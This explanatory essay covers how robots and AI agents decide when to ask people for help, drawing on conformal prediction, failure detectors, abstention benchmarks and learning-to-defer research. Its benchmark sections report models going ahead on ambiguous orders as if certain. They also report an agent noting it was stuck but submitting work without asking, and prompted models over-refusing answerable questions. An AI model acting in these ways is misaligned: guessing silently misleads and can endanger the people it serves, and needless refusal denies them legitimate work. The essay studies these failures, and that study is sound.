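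Care homes have the same problem. In the review *Medication administration in aged care facilities*, 19 studies raised concerns about interruptions and competing demands, and one staff member wanted a sign on the medicine trolley reading "Leave me alone". But another review, summarised by the US healthcare research agency AHRQ, found that efforts to reduce interruptions had left medication errors largely unchanged, and it warned that patients need some interruptions.

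The price of a question should therefore depend on what the person is doing. Horvitz and Apacible, in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, asked office workers in 2003 how many dollars they would pay to avoid being disturbed in different situations. Their software estimated the probability of each situation from calendars, computer use, sound and video, and calculated an average price. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the nurse is laying tables, when she would pay 10 cents to be left alone, and a 20 per cent chance that she is counting tablets, when she would pay $5. The expected cost is

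0.8 × $0.10 + 0.2 × $5 = $1.08

and nearly all of it comes from the less likely situation. The robot should wait until it knows she has put the tablets away, unless its question is urgent.

Measuring interruptions in dollars makes them easy to compare, but it is a poor way to judge whose attention matters. A care worker earning little more than the minimum wage will offer to pay less than a surgeon to avoid the same annoyance because she has less money. Her offer also leaves out the harm to a resident who gets the wrong tablet because she was interrupted, unless she thinks to include it.

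### Who sets the costs

Whoever chooses these numbers decides what each person has to put up with. If a firm assigns zero value to the care worker's attention, the threshold in Pathak and Krishna's example rises from 0.59 to 0.94, and the robot interrupts her whenever it is less than 94 per cent sure. The firm gets better results from a cheap robot, while she does extra work that nobody budgets for. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) warns of a similar effect when a robot overestimates how willing someone is to help.

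Leaving out harm to other people has the opposite effect. Suppose a mistake costs 10 units, of which 4 are the firm's own losses in food and time and 6 fall on a resident who gets soup in her lap. If the firm counts only its own losses, the robot will ask only when its chance of being right is below 6 per cent. In practice it will hardly ever ask, which would look like a strength in a sales demonstration.

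Researchers also decide how many questions a prevented mistake is worth, sometimes without anybody noticing. *PACT* (2026) scores robots by dividing their accuracy by one plus the number of questions per step. A robot that gets 80 of 100 steps right without asking scores 0.8. If it asks 25 questions and gets all 100 right, it still scores 0.8, so the 25 questions exactly offset the 20 mistakes they prevent. That may be fair when a mistake means fetching the wrong spoon, but a robot tuned to this score would ask too rarely when a mistake means putting metal in a microwave.

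It makes sense to let the people who answer a robot's questions help decide when it asks. LookOut's users could adjust its costs or thresholds themselves, and a care worker certainly knows better than the manufacturer when an interruption is harmful. But if she alone controls the setting, she can silence the robot on a bad evening and leave the residents worse off. It would be fairer to let staff decide how much weight an interruption gets, and to have the residents or their families help decide how much weight each kind of harm gets. The manager should then write the figures down where all of them can see and challenge them.

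Even penalties that accurately reflect a home's priorities can produce a result that many people would reject. Suppose the home sets a penalty of 1,000 for a burn and 3 for a question, and the care worker always answers correctly. If serving soup without asking carries a 0.2 per cent risk of a burn, the expected penalty is 2, which is less than the penalty for asking, so the robot doesn't ask. At 30 suppers an evening, this would save the staff 10,950 questions a year, but residents would be burned about 22 times.

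Someone who thinks only harms and benefits matter can reply that a penalty of 1,000 for a burn was too low, and a penalty of 10,000 would indeed make the robot ask. The other reply is that no number of saved interruptions entitles a home to expose a resident to that risk without her agreement, so the home should first set a maximum risk and weigh harms and benefits only among options that stay below it. Conformal prediction similarly starts from an acceptable error rate instead of a penalty. It is a statistical method that keeps the right option in the robot's set of choices at a chosen rate. The manager can use both approaches, with a fixed limit on the risk of injury and penalties for lesser problems such as cold soup.

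## Making the robot's uncertainty reliable enough to act on

Penalties and fixed limits both depend on knowing how likely the robot is to be right. Language models assign probabilities to what they write, but a robot that relied on them directly would often ask for help unnecessarily and fail to ask when it should.

### Why the model's own confidence is a poor trigger

A language model writes a plan one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of the whole plan is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in it. Each extra token makes this product smaller, so a detailed plan tends to score lower than a terse one, even when the detailed plan is better. The model also divides its probability among different wordings of the same plan. Even if almost all of the probability goes to opening the drawer and putting the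 sponge inside, each way of phrasing that plan can have a low probability.

Making the model choose between lettered options avoids both problems, but the probabilities it assigns to the letters can still be wrong. Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right, so a well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.8. Ren and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured options D and E over A and B, whatever those options were.

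They also tried using the probabilities from another model, Google's PaLM 2, without correcting them. The robot added up the most probable options until the total reached the success rate they wanted, and asked for help if that took more than one option. When they aimed for 75 per cent, it asked at 87 per cent of steps. Aiming for 58 per cent was enough to get 76 per cent of plans right, so PaLM 2 was underconfident on this task. Pathak and Krishna found the opposite fault in Cosmos-Reason2, which was always fully confident. Because the errors go in both directions, a builder cannot correct them with a rule of thumb such as "ask below 0.8".

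### How KnowNo decides whether to ask

KnowNo, the system that Ren and colleagues published in 2023, corrects for these errors with conformal prediction. It works in five steps:

1. Generate options. The language model reads the order and a description of what the robot sees, then writes four different next steps. The software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here".
2. Score them. The software asks the model which letter is right and records the probability it gives to each one.
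3. Calibrate. Before the robot starts work, its builders collect cases like those it will meet, and a person marks the right option in each. The score of a case is one minus the model's confidence in the right option, so a high score means that the model did badly.
4. Form the prediction set. The software keeps every option whose confidence is above a threshold that it calculates from the calibration scores.
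5. Act or ask. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it shows a person the remaining options and asks her to choose.

In symbols, f(x, y) is the model's confidence in option y in situation x, N is the number of calibration cases and ε is the acceptable error rate. The score of case i, whose right option is yᵢ, is

sᵢ = 1 − f(xᵢ, yᵢ)

The cut-off q is the kth smallest of the N scores, where

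k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. The prediction set is

C(x) = {y : f(x, y) ≥ 1 − q}

Suppose the care home has 19 calibration cases and accepts an error rate of 10 per cent. Then k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so q is the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.70, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.30. The care worker now tells it to put the bowl in the microwave:

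| Option | Confidence | In the prediction set? |
|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.48 | Yes |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.35 | Yes |
| Put both bowls in the microwave | 0.08 | No |
| Leave both bowls on the counter | 0.05 | No |
| An option not listed here | 0.04 | No |

Two options remain, so the robot asks which bowl she means. If its confidence had been 0.75 for the plastic bowl and 0.15 for the metal one, it would have gone ahead.

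The method works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 are ranked. The chance that it falls in the lowest 18 places is therefore 18 ÷ 20, or 90 per cent, and whenever it does, the right option is in the prediction set.

This argument doesn't require the model's confidence to be accurate. A worse model gives less confidence to the right options, which lowers the threshold, so more options pass it and the robot asks for help more often. On a set of kitchen tasks with a target of 85 per cent, Ren and colleagues got 87 per cent of plans right with both PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, but the help rate was 67 per cent with PaLM 2 and 86 per cent with GPT-3.5.

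### How much the 90 per cent promises

The 90 per cent is an average over the sets of 19 cases that the home might have collected. There is about an 8 per cent chance that an unlucky set of cases will give a threshold so poor that the prediction set leaves out the right option more than a fifth of the time. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and aimed for a slightly lower error rate, so that they could be 99 per cent sure of reaching their target. Labelling 400 single decisions took them about an hour and a half. Even without the lower error rate, with 400 cases and a 90 per cent target, there would be less than a 1 per cent chance that the prediction set included the right option less than 86 per cent of the time.

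Small calibration sets also rule out very low error rates. With 19 cases and a target error rate of 4 per cent, k is 20. There is no 20th smallest score among 19, so the robot would have to keep every option and ask every time. A target of one error in a thousand requires at least 999 cases. Conformal prediction is therefore a practical way to limit ordinary mistakes, but preventing rare burns also requires physical safeguards, such as a lid on the soup.

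The guarantee also holds only on average across all kinds of order. If one order in ten involves the microwave, the prediction set could contain the right option for 95 per cent of the other orders and only 45 per cent of the microwave ones, and the overall rate would still be 90 per cent. The manager can deal with this by calibrating separately for orders that involve heat, but this requires collecting enough examples of them.

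### Tasks with many steps

Delivering supper takes many decisions, and the early ones affect what the robot sees later, so the steps are not independent cases. Ren and colleagues treat the whole task as a single case. Its confidence is the lowest that the model gave to the right option at any step:

f(task) = min over t of f(xₜ, yₜ)

If the model gave the right options 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8 at three steps, the task's confidence is the lowest of the three, 0.6, and its score is 0.4. The software then calculates q from these scores as before and uses the same threshold at every step. When the lowest confidence is above the threshold, so are all the others. With a 10 per cent error rate, the right option is therefore in the set at every step in at least 90 per cent of tasks. Calibrating three steps separately at 10 per cent each could leave the right option out of at least one set in as many as 30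 per cent of tasks.

This makes the robot ask more questions, because one difficult step in a calibration task lowers the threshold for easy steps too. Labelling is also slower, and took about four hours for 400 cases.

Ren and colleagues tested this version on a robot arm that sorted three toy food items per trial for an imaginary person who liked eggs and fruit and disliked doughnuts and sweets. The language model had access to only some of these preferences. With a target success rate of 75 per cent, the arm completed 74 per cent of 50 trials, compared with 38 per cent when it always followed the model's top choice. It asked for help at 58 per cent of steps and at least once in 92 per cent of trials. A method that instead added up the model's probabilities completed 72 per cent of trials, but asked for help at 72 per cent of steps and at least once in every trial.

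These results are now mainly of historical interest, because today's models plan far better than PaLM 2. The method worked as intended, but a care worker would save little time with a robot that needed her help in 92 per cent of its tasks. Part of that help rate comes from the test itself, because the researchers withheld preferences that the robot needed, and even a perfect reasoner would have had to ask for some of them.

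### When the guarantee fails

The calculation assumes the helper always answers correctly. If the robot asked about every order and the care worker picked the wrong option one time in twenty, the result would be 85.5 per cent instead of the 90 per cent target.

It also assumes that the robot has described the scene correctly and can carry out what it decides. If the camera mistakes a metal bowl for a plastic one, the robot may be confident in a plan based on that mistake. In the kitchen tests with a real robot, KnowNo chose the right plan 87 per cent of the time but completed only 76 per cent of the tasks. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers neither perception nor movement.

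Finally, the new cases have to resemble the old ones. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that this assumption is less plausible when decisions follow one another. Treating a whole task as one case accounts for the links between its steps, but new tasks may still not resemble the old ones if the household buys new crockery or hires a cook who gives orders differently.

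The home can recalibrate the robot from time to time, using both the questions staff have answered and a random sample of cases where the robot went ahead without asking. Someone has to check that sample. The answered questions cover only cases where the robot was unsure, so they can't show how often it was confident and wrong.

### Getting by with fewer questions

With conformal prediction, the robot asks more questions when the language model's scores are poor, so most of KnowNo's successors try to improve the scores. *Introspective Planning* does this by giving the model worked examples to reason from. For 400 tasks with known answers, the model first writes an explanation of why each answer is right. When a new order arrives, the software finds the three most similar tasks and shows the model their explanations. The model then reasons about the new order before scoring the options. Conformal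 prediction works as in KnowNo, but the robot asks fewer unnecessary questions for the same target.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) separates uncertainty about what the person wants from uncertainty about what the robot can do. If a person tells the robot to insert a block into "the hole" and there are two holes, the model first assigns a probability to each hole the person might mean. It then predicts where the robot's planned movements would lead and estimates how well they would achieve each of those aims. If the robot has identified the right hole but is likely to miss it, asking which hole the person means won't help. The method lowered the help rate and made the model less overconfident about things the robot could not do.

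*CoFineLLM* (2025) further trains the planner itself to produce small prediction sets, then applies conformal prediction as usual. This substantially reduced how often the robot asked for help, and the system also performed well on a real robot with tasks unlike those used for calibration. That experimental result is encouraging, but the mathematical guarantee does not extend to such tasks.

A low help rate can also be a bad sign, because a robot should ask when an order is ambiguous. *Introspective Planning* therefore adds two measures. The overask rate is the share of clear tasks in which the robot is unsure. The overstep rate is how often it is wrong when it is sure.

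Suppose the care worker gives the robot 60 clear orders and 40 ambiguous ones. It asks about 12 of the clear orders and 30 of the ambiguous ones, and makes 6 mistakes in the 58 cases where it goes ahead. Its overask rate is 20 per cent and its overstep rate is about 10 per cent. Its help rate of 42 per cent is close to the 40 per cent of an ideal robot, which would ask about only the ambiguous orders.

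A robot can be right to ask for help but still include a wrong option in its question. If a resident wants a soda and the prediction set contains Coke, Sprite and an apple, the robot should ask, but it shouldn't offer the apple. *Introspective Planning* counts such sets separately because neither the help rate nor the success rate shows them.

### Detecting failure in robots that output movements

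Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction and directly outputs movements, such as small changes in the gripper's position. Because these robots don't choose between written steps, there are no lettered options to score. Failures also often start after the robot has interpreted the instruction correctly, for instance when a wet plate slips. These robots need a monitor that watches the movement and raises an alarm.

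*SAFE* (2025) predicts failure from the numbers inside the robot's model, which tend to become similar in failing runs even when the tasks are different. A small program trained on successful and failed runs turns these numbers into a failure score at each moment, adding less than 1 per cent to the model's computing time. The probabilities of the model's own output tokens were much less useful. For a model called OpenVLA on tasks new to the detector, failure scores based on these probabilities were higher for the failed run in 50 to 54 per cent of pairs of one failed and one successful run, where guessing would give 50. The figures for two versions of the *SAFE* detector were 72 and 73 per cent, and their averages on new tasks across four simulated set-ups were 77 and 78 per cent.

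*SAFE* also uses conformal prediction to decide when the score is high enough for an alarm. It uses a set of successful runs to calculate an upper limit that changes over the course of a task, so that only a chosen share of new successful runs should ever cross it. This limits false alarms but not missed failures. If the share is set at 10 per cent in a home that serves 30 suppers an evening, the detector could raise about three false alarms on an evening without failures, and still miss a plate that slips the next day. The guarantee also covers only tasks like those in the calibration runs, although the experiments included others.

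Collecting failed runs is slow and can break things, so *VLA-FAIL* (2026) does without them. It checks whether the model's internal numbers look unlike those from its training data, and whether its successive plans agree. Many of these models plan a series of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again. If the new plan contradicts the rest of the old one, the robot is probably behaving erratically. *SAFE* criticises treating anything unfamiliar as a failure, since a general-purpose robot constantly meets new tasks. This criticism matters less for *VLA-FAIL*, which is meant for models trained further for particular work, such as one home's supper round.

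These models are still sensitive to differences between training and use. *SAFECAST* (2026) addresses this by training and calibrating the detector on deliberately altered versions of the same situations. *FailureSpot* (2026) tries to identify the moment when a run starts to go wrong. That timing is important for a slipping plate, because an alarm after it hits the floor comes too late to prevent the fall.

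Detecting a failure is also easier than identifying its type. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tests whether a detector can name the type of failure after raising an alarm. On a real robot, with five possible types, it was right up to 57 per cent of the time on tasks it had seen in training, but at most 22 per cent of the time on new ones, where guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. An alarm from such a detector is a reasonable cue to stop and check another sensor or call someone to look, but not a basis for choosing a repair automatically.

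### Do models hold back when they should?

Conformal prediction is added to a model, but several benchmarks test whether models abstain without it when they should not go ahead. On RoboAbstention, a set of 6,069 faulty instructions published by Yeke and colleagues in May 2026, the best model abstained only 39.0 per cent of the time, but better prompting raised the abstention rate of Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview from 16.5 to 93.6 per cent.

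The models did worst on ambiguous instructions, like the supper robot's order about the bowls. On average, the six models abstained on 41.3 per cent of instructions that mentioned an object missing from the picture, but on only 2.6 per cent of those that could refer to several objects. GPT-5.4 went ahead on all 420 of these ambiguous instructions. Its most common failure in the researchers' breakdown was to pick a plausible object and carry on as if the choice were certain. More reasoning didn't help. GPT-5.4 Mini abstained on 14.2 per cent of all instructions with reasoning turned off and 9.8 per cent at the highest setting, possibly because it used the extra reasoning to find ways around the problem.

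The standard prompt probably contributed to these low rates. It told the model to be "action-oriented" and to respond as a robot attempting the task, and it never mentioned that the model could decline. The improved prompt stated that the model could decline, listed nearly all the kinds of faulty instruction in the benchmark and gave an example of each. The 93.6 per cent figure therefore shows that the model can apply a list of known problems, but not that it would detect one missing from the list. The figure comes from a subset of 1,000 instructions, on which the same model abstained 18.2 per cent of the time with the standard prompt.

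Yeke and colleagues did not measure whether the improved prompt also made the model refuse orders it should have followed. They counted some debatable responses as failures. In one, GPT-5.4 offered to search a desk for a missing note and pick it up if it found it, which many people would want a robot to do before bothering them.

*When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) did include good requests. Its benchmark, AbstainEQA, has 1,636 questions about the inside of buildings that a robot can answer from what it has seen, and 1,636 that it can't. For example, it can't answer "What is on the white cabinet?" when there are several white cabinets. When the researchers had 50 people write 500 questions for a robot, 32.4 per cent of the questions lacked information it would need.

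The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, abstained on 42.79 per cent of the unanswerable questions, compared with 91.17 per cent for people. Prompting raised the rate here as well, but AbstainEQA shows what it cost:

| System and prompt | Abstained when it should | Share of abstentions that were justified | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, standard prompt | 28.6% | 76.9% | 63.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, general advice to abstain | 75.9% | 56.8% | 45.9% |
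| HM-EQA, standard prompt | 27.2% | 56.8% | 51.8% |
| HM-EQA, detailed advice to abstain | 99.5% | 49.9% | 23.6% |

Half of the questions were answerable, so a system that refused them all would have been justified in 50 per cent of its abstentions. With detailed advice, HM-EQA, a system that explores a building before it answers, did no better than that. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a small model, and a stronger one such as Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 may lose much less, but RoboAbstention does not show whether it would.

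Further training gave better results, but tests by Wu and colleagues suggest that the model relied mostly on the wording of the questions. After training, the small Qwen model abstained on 83 per cent of the unanswerable questions, and 89 per cent of its abstentions were justified. It did almost as well when the researchers replaced the pictures with random ones, and a simple program that saw only the words of the question got similar results. Both had apparently learned that questions containing words such as "who" were usually unanswerable. A robot in a real home can't rely on wording alone, because the same words can be clear in one room and ambiguous in the next.

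### What newer models can do

The clearest evidence on recent models comes from software work. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and removed, blurred or contradicted three to five essential pieces of information in each. The AI agent could question a simulated colleague, who supplied a missing piece if the question was about it and otherwise replied "irrelevant question". The agent usually discovered what was missing only after it had started work.

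They score the questions with a measure called Ask-F1:

Ask-F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Precision, P, is the share of questions that are relevant, and recall, R, is the share of the missing pieces that the agent asks about. An agent that asks 50 questions, of which 8 per cent are relevant, and finds 80 per cent of the missing pieces scores 14.5 per cent. The measure penalises both silent guessing and constant questions. Unlike the cost threshold in the previous section, it treats every question as equally annoying and every gap as equally serious.

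In April 2026, models solved 75 to 89 per cent of the tasks when they had all the information, but only 4 to 24 per cent when they had to decide whether to ask. Trinh and colleagues found that GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing, while Claude Opus 4.6 often wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work without asking.

That gap has since narrowed a lot. On 5 December 2026, the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.67 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.33, compared with 9.67 for GPT-5.4. These figures appear to be the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in April with 24 per cent, has 38.33 on the same leaderboard, so the testing may also have changed, but that cannot explain a difference as large as that between GPT-5.4 and the current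 leaders.

This makes the robot results look dated. Yeke and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and models of a similar age, and Wu and colleagues tested even older ones. Newer models would probably do better on both benchmarks, but software is an easier setting for this skill, because an agent can reread a file and nothing physical goes wrong while it thinks. The share of tasks solved also doesn't measure how many irrelevant questions a model asked, which Ask-F1 would.

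A care home can run its own small test. Half of the orders should be ones that any care worker could carry out without asking, and the other half should need a question. Both halves should use the same words, because Wu and colleagues' trained model relied on wording. For example, the tester can say "put the bowl in the microwave" with one suitable bowl on the counter, then say it again with two, and record whether the robot asks only the second time.

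## Training the robot to ask from experience

If the robot fails that test, better instructions may not be enough. KnowNo's builders set its threshold before it starts work, using examples that somebody has labelled. A robot can also learn when to ask from its own record of which attempts failed, when somebody stepped in and whether that did any good. The main methods need different things from people and go wrong in different ways:

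| Method | What people supply | What the robot learns to do | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from corrections | Control of the robot when it struggles | Copy them, and call when a situation is unfamiliar or risky | It copies clumsy help |
| Learning to defer | Their answers to many cases, right and wrong | Pass on cases where they are more likely to be right | A new helper has different strengths |
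| Learning what it can't undo | Resets, and labels for when it got stuck | Avoid getting stuck, and call when it is | It has to get stuck to learn |
| Learning from past alerts | Responses to earlier calls | Call when that led to good results | The measure of "good results" leaves something out |

### Learning from corrections

In imitation learning, people demonstrate a task and the robot learns to predict what they would do in each situation. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain why one mistake can lead to more. Suppose the robot tilts a tray that the demonstrators always held level. They never showed it what to do with a tilted tray, so it is likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from the situations in the demonstrations.

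If the robot has a probability ε of making a mistake at each step in the situations from the demonstrations, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes on average over T steps. With a 1 per cent error rate and 50 steps, that is 25 mistakes. If one mistake didn't lead to others, the average would be 0.5.

DAgger has the robot attempt the task and make mistakes. An expert then marks what she would have done in each situation the robot reached, and the robot retrains on the old and new examples together. After enough rounds, the extra loss from its mistakes is at most about uTε, where ε is its error rate in the situations it gets itself into and u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If she can level the tray in a moment, u is small, but if the soup has already spilled, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

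Commercial training data often leaves out such trouble. The Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, who steers robot arms through pouring the same cup of coffee hundreds of times for the start-up Encord. When he spills, he deletes the record. That is a sensible way to teach pouring, but a robot trained only on clean runs has no example of what to do after a spill. Even successful runs can teach bad habits. The Robot Report points out that remote operators can't feel what they touch or judge depth reliably, so they move slowly and overcorrect, and the robot learns to do the same.

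DAgger doesn't teach the robot to ask, and it needs an expert to label many situations. Several later methods let a person take control instead. With HG-DAgger, the person decides when to step in, so they have to watch constantly. With SafeDAgger, the robot calls the person when it predicts that its next movement would differ too much from theirs. LazyDAgger makes the interventions longer, so control switches between the person and the robot less often.

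Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, argue that a difference in movement is a poor measure of danger. It hardly matters while an arm crosses empty space, but it matters a lot when a spoon is near somebody's mouth. Their robot calls for either of two reasons:

- **Novelty.** Several versions of its policy, each trained on a different sample of the demonstrations, disagree about what to do next.
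- **Risk.** It estimates a low chance of finishing the task from its present position, even if that position is familiar.

The supervisor sets a budget, such as 1 per cent of time steps, and the software sets each threshold so that 1 per cent of past situations exceed it. The robot takes back control only when its proposed movement is close to the supervisor's and the risk is below the median for past situations. This stricter test stops control from switching back and forth.

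On a simulated task of threading a ring over a cylinder, the trained robot succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger, 48 for LazyDAgger and 24 for plain imitation. Removing either trigger reduced the trained robot's successes to 49. When the robot could call for help, it succeeded in all 20 attempts.

Whether this saves the supervisor any trouble depends on how costly it is to interrupt her. Hoque and colleagues measure her burden as the actions she takes plus a fixed delay for each intervention. In successful training runs, ThriftyDAgger needed 0.88 interventions and 43.6 of her actions on average, and LazyDAgger needed 1.46 and 13.2. If each interruption costs as much as L actions, ThriftyDAgger is less of a burden only when

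0.88L + 43.6 < 1.46L + 13.2

which means that L must be above about 52. A care worker who has to put down a spoon, wash her hands and cross the dining room may well lose that much time, but a remote operator already sitting at the controls probably won't.

Ten people also supervised three simulated robots and played a card-matching game between the robots' requests for help. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average, compared with 5.1 with LazyDAgger. The participants found 33 pairs of cards instead of 21 and had to step in slightly less often.

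The budget is easy to understand, but it measures how much help people are willing to give, which may not be how much the robot needs. If the software keeps resetting the thresholds from recent situations, the robot will ask for help with its riskiest 1 per cent of situations whether it is excellent or terrible. Hoque and colleagues suggest a lower budget at night, when fewer operators are available. In a care home this would be safe only if the robot also did less at night, because tasks such as handling wet plates are just as risky then.

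### Learning who is more likely to be right

All of these methods assume that the supervisor makes better decisions than the robot. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) drops that assumption. In its example, a program that looks for skin cancer is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the program should decide those cases itself, despite its low confidence. Conversely, it should pass cases to the doctor even when its confidence is fairly high, if the doctor is better still.

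Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the goal as a single quantity to minimise:

L(h, r) = E[ ℓ(x, y, h(x)) · 1{r(x) = 0} + ℓₑ(x, y, m) · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

Here x is the situation, y is the right answer, h(x) is the machine's answer and m is the helper's. The function r is 0 when the machine answers and 1 when the helper does. The loss from the machine's answer is ℓ, and the loss from passing the case on is ℓₑ, which can include a penalty for interrupting the helper. Each 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so only one of the two losses counts in each case. E is the average over all cases.

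If every mistake costs 1 and asking is free, the best rule is to defer when

max P(y | x) ≤ P(m = y | x)

The robot should defer to the helper when its own best answer is no more likely to be right than the helper's. If asking a question carries a penalty c, the robot should defer only when its probability of being right is at most the helper's minus c.

Suppose the robot thinks the care worker means the plastic bowl with probability 0.6 and the metal one with probability 0.4, and the helper is right about such cases 80 per cent of the time. Asking would reduce the chance of a mistake from 0.4 to 0.2, so the robot should ask unless asking is more than a fifth as bad as making a mistake. If the helper is instead an agency worker who is right only half of the time, the robot should choose for itself, even though it is no more certain than before.

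A learning algorithm can't easily minimise L directly, because a tiny change in the model can flip a decision from answering to deferring. Mozannar and Sontag therefore add "defer" to the list of possible answers and train the model on a smoother loss:

−log p(y) − 1{m = y} · log p(defer)

The model learns to give the right answer in every training case, and also to defer in those the helper got right. They proved that a model that perfectly minimises this loss makes the same choices as the best rule. In the example with the better helper, the model's outputs would be 0.33 for the plastic bowl, 0.22 for the metal one and 0.44 for deferring, so it would defer.

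Training both decisions together also helps a small model, which can't learn everything. If the care worker knows every resident's favourite bowl but often misjudges how hot the soup is, the model should learn a lot about temperature and leave the choice of bowl to her.

The method needs both the helper's answer and the right answer for each training case. A robot's log normally has the helper's answers only for the cases in which the robot asked for help, and these are unlikely to be typical. The home would have to ask the helper about some easy cases too, and somebody else would have to check her answers. Madras and colleagues suggest collecting answers from many people, because their mistakes tend to follow common patterns. That saves work, but a robot trained on the average helper's answers won't account for the particular strengths of the helper on shift.

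They also consider biased helpers. If a doctor's decisions are biased against one group of patients, a less biased program should defer to the doctor less often on that group's cases, which is an advantage over a robot that always trusts people. But the method compares people and robots only by the results of their decisions. When a resident refuses supper, the resident should decide, even if the robot is better at predicting what is good for him. The builder has to exclude such decisions from the training and make the robot always leave them to the resident.

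### Mistakes that the robot can't undo

In reinforcement learning, a robot tries things and learns from a numerical reward. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens when a robot gets into a situation it can't leave by itself, such as after pushing a block off the table. The paper calls such a situation irreversible, although a person can put the block back.

Their system, PAINT, learns to recognise these situations and gives them the lowest reward, so the robot learns to avoid them. The robot calls a person when PAINT classifies its current situation as one of them. The call therefore comes after the block has fallen, but blocks fall less often as training goes on.

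With PAINT, a person doesn't have to label every moment of a run as stuck or not stuck. Once the robot is stuck, it stays stuck until somebody helps, so the software only has to find the moment it got stuck. It requests a label for the middle of the run, then for the middle of whichever half contains that moment, and so on. A run of 1,000 steps takes about 10 labels instead of 1,000. In simulated object-handling tasks, PAINT needed around 100 interventions in 3 million training steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods.

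A robot can't learn to avoid scalding residents this way, because it would have to scald some of them first. It needs to practise in simulation or with cold water, or to learn from somebody who already knows what is dangerous. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) examines when learning from such a person can come with a mathematical guarantee. It defines a catastrophe as any irreparable harm. The learner tries to maximise its chance of never causing one, which is the product of its chances of getting through each step safely. A robot that serves each supper safely with probability 0.999 has only a 37 per cent chance of serving 1,000 suppers without a catastrophe, and a home with 30 residents serves that many in about five weeks.

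The first result is that, in general, a learner must keep asking its mentor for help at a steady rate forever, or it will almost certainly cause a catastrophe. The second result applies when the mentor's way of acting is simple enough for an ordinary algorithm to learn in settings where mistakes do no lasting harm. In that case, a learner that asks for help can learn to act like the mentor even in settings where mistakes do lasting harm. It asks less often over time, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's.

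A robot could avoid every catastrophe by never leaving its charging station. The follow-up by Plaut and colleagues on irreversible mistakes, mentioned earlier, addresses this by also covering how well the learner does its task. They allow for an imperfect mentor, but a robot that learns from a careless mentor may end up just as careless. They report that Vanessa Kosoy proved in 2019 that a learner can eventually do as well as possible if the mentor always acts safely and sometimes takes the best action.

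Both results assume that similar situations are alike in what is safe. They also assume that the mentor always answers in time, which a busy care home can't promise. The theorems are a good argument for having the robot ask about anything unfamiliar, but they can't guarantee that a particular robot is safe.

### A robot that learned from past alerts

The tunnel-exploration study by Jiang and colleagues is the most complete test of a learned policy for asking for help. The policy's inputs are the last 100 time steps of the robot's movement, the area it has explored, the obstacles around it and the time since the last alert. After an alert, the operator can guide the robot by placing a waypoint on a map.

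Jiang and colleagues trained it on records of 134 simulated runs, expanded with simulated operators modelled on 27 real ones. Its predictions of the robot's progress with and without help teach it to interpret the situation, but they don't trigger alerts directly. The alerts depend on a third output, which estimates the total future reward from asking and from carrying on. The reward works like this:

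| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| The robot explores new ground | +1 |
| It explores nothing new | −1 |
| It alerts, a person steps in, and the explored area grows by Δ | 1 + 10 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ)) |
| It alerts, a person steps in, and nothing improves | −1 |
| It alerts, nobody responds, and it makes progress anyway | −1 |
| It alerts, nobody responds, and it stays stuck | +1 |

The last rule is a reasonable way to judge the alert, because the robot did need help and shouldn't learn to keep quiet just because the operator was busy. But if this reward adds to the −1 for making no progress, a stuck robot gets 0 for alerting an unresponsive operator and −1 for waiting quietly, so the rule favours calling her again. The reward doesn't depend on what she is doing, so in a care home it wouldn't discourage the robot from interrupting a nurse while she counts tablets. The builder should at least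 limit repeat calls, and should penalise each one according to how busy she is.

The reward for successful help is also generous. It starts at 6 for the slightest gain in explored area and approaches 11 as the gain grows, so gains beyond a few square metres add little. The robot can earn this reward even when it would have got going by itself, as long as somebody steps in. To check whether people were helping, the researchers replayed 40 situations with and without an intervention. The robot explored an average of 7.7 square metres more with the intervention, so the help was usually useful, at least in simulation.

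Twenty people then supervised a real robot outdoors, the four-legged Spot from Boston Dynamics. Each did three ten-minute sessions in random order, one with no alerts, one with alerts from fixed thresholds and one with alerts from the learned policy. Throughout, they also had to check whether the robot had labelled objects correctly.

| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed thresholds | Learned policy |
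|---|---|---|---|
| Explored area (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
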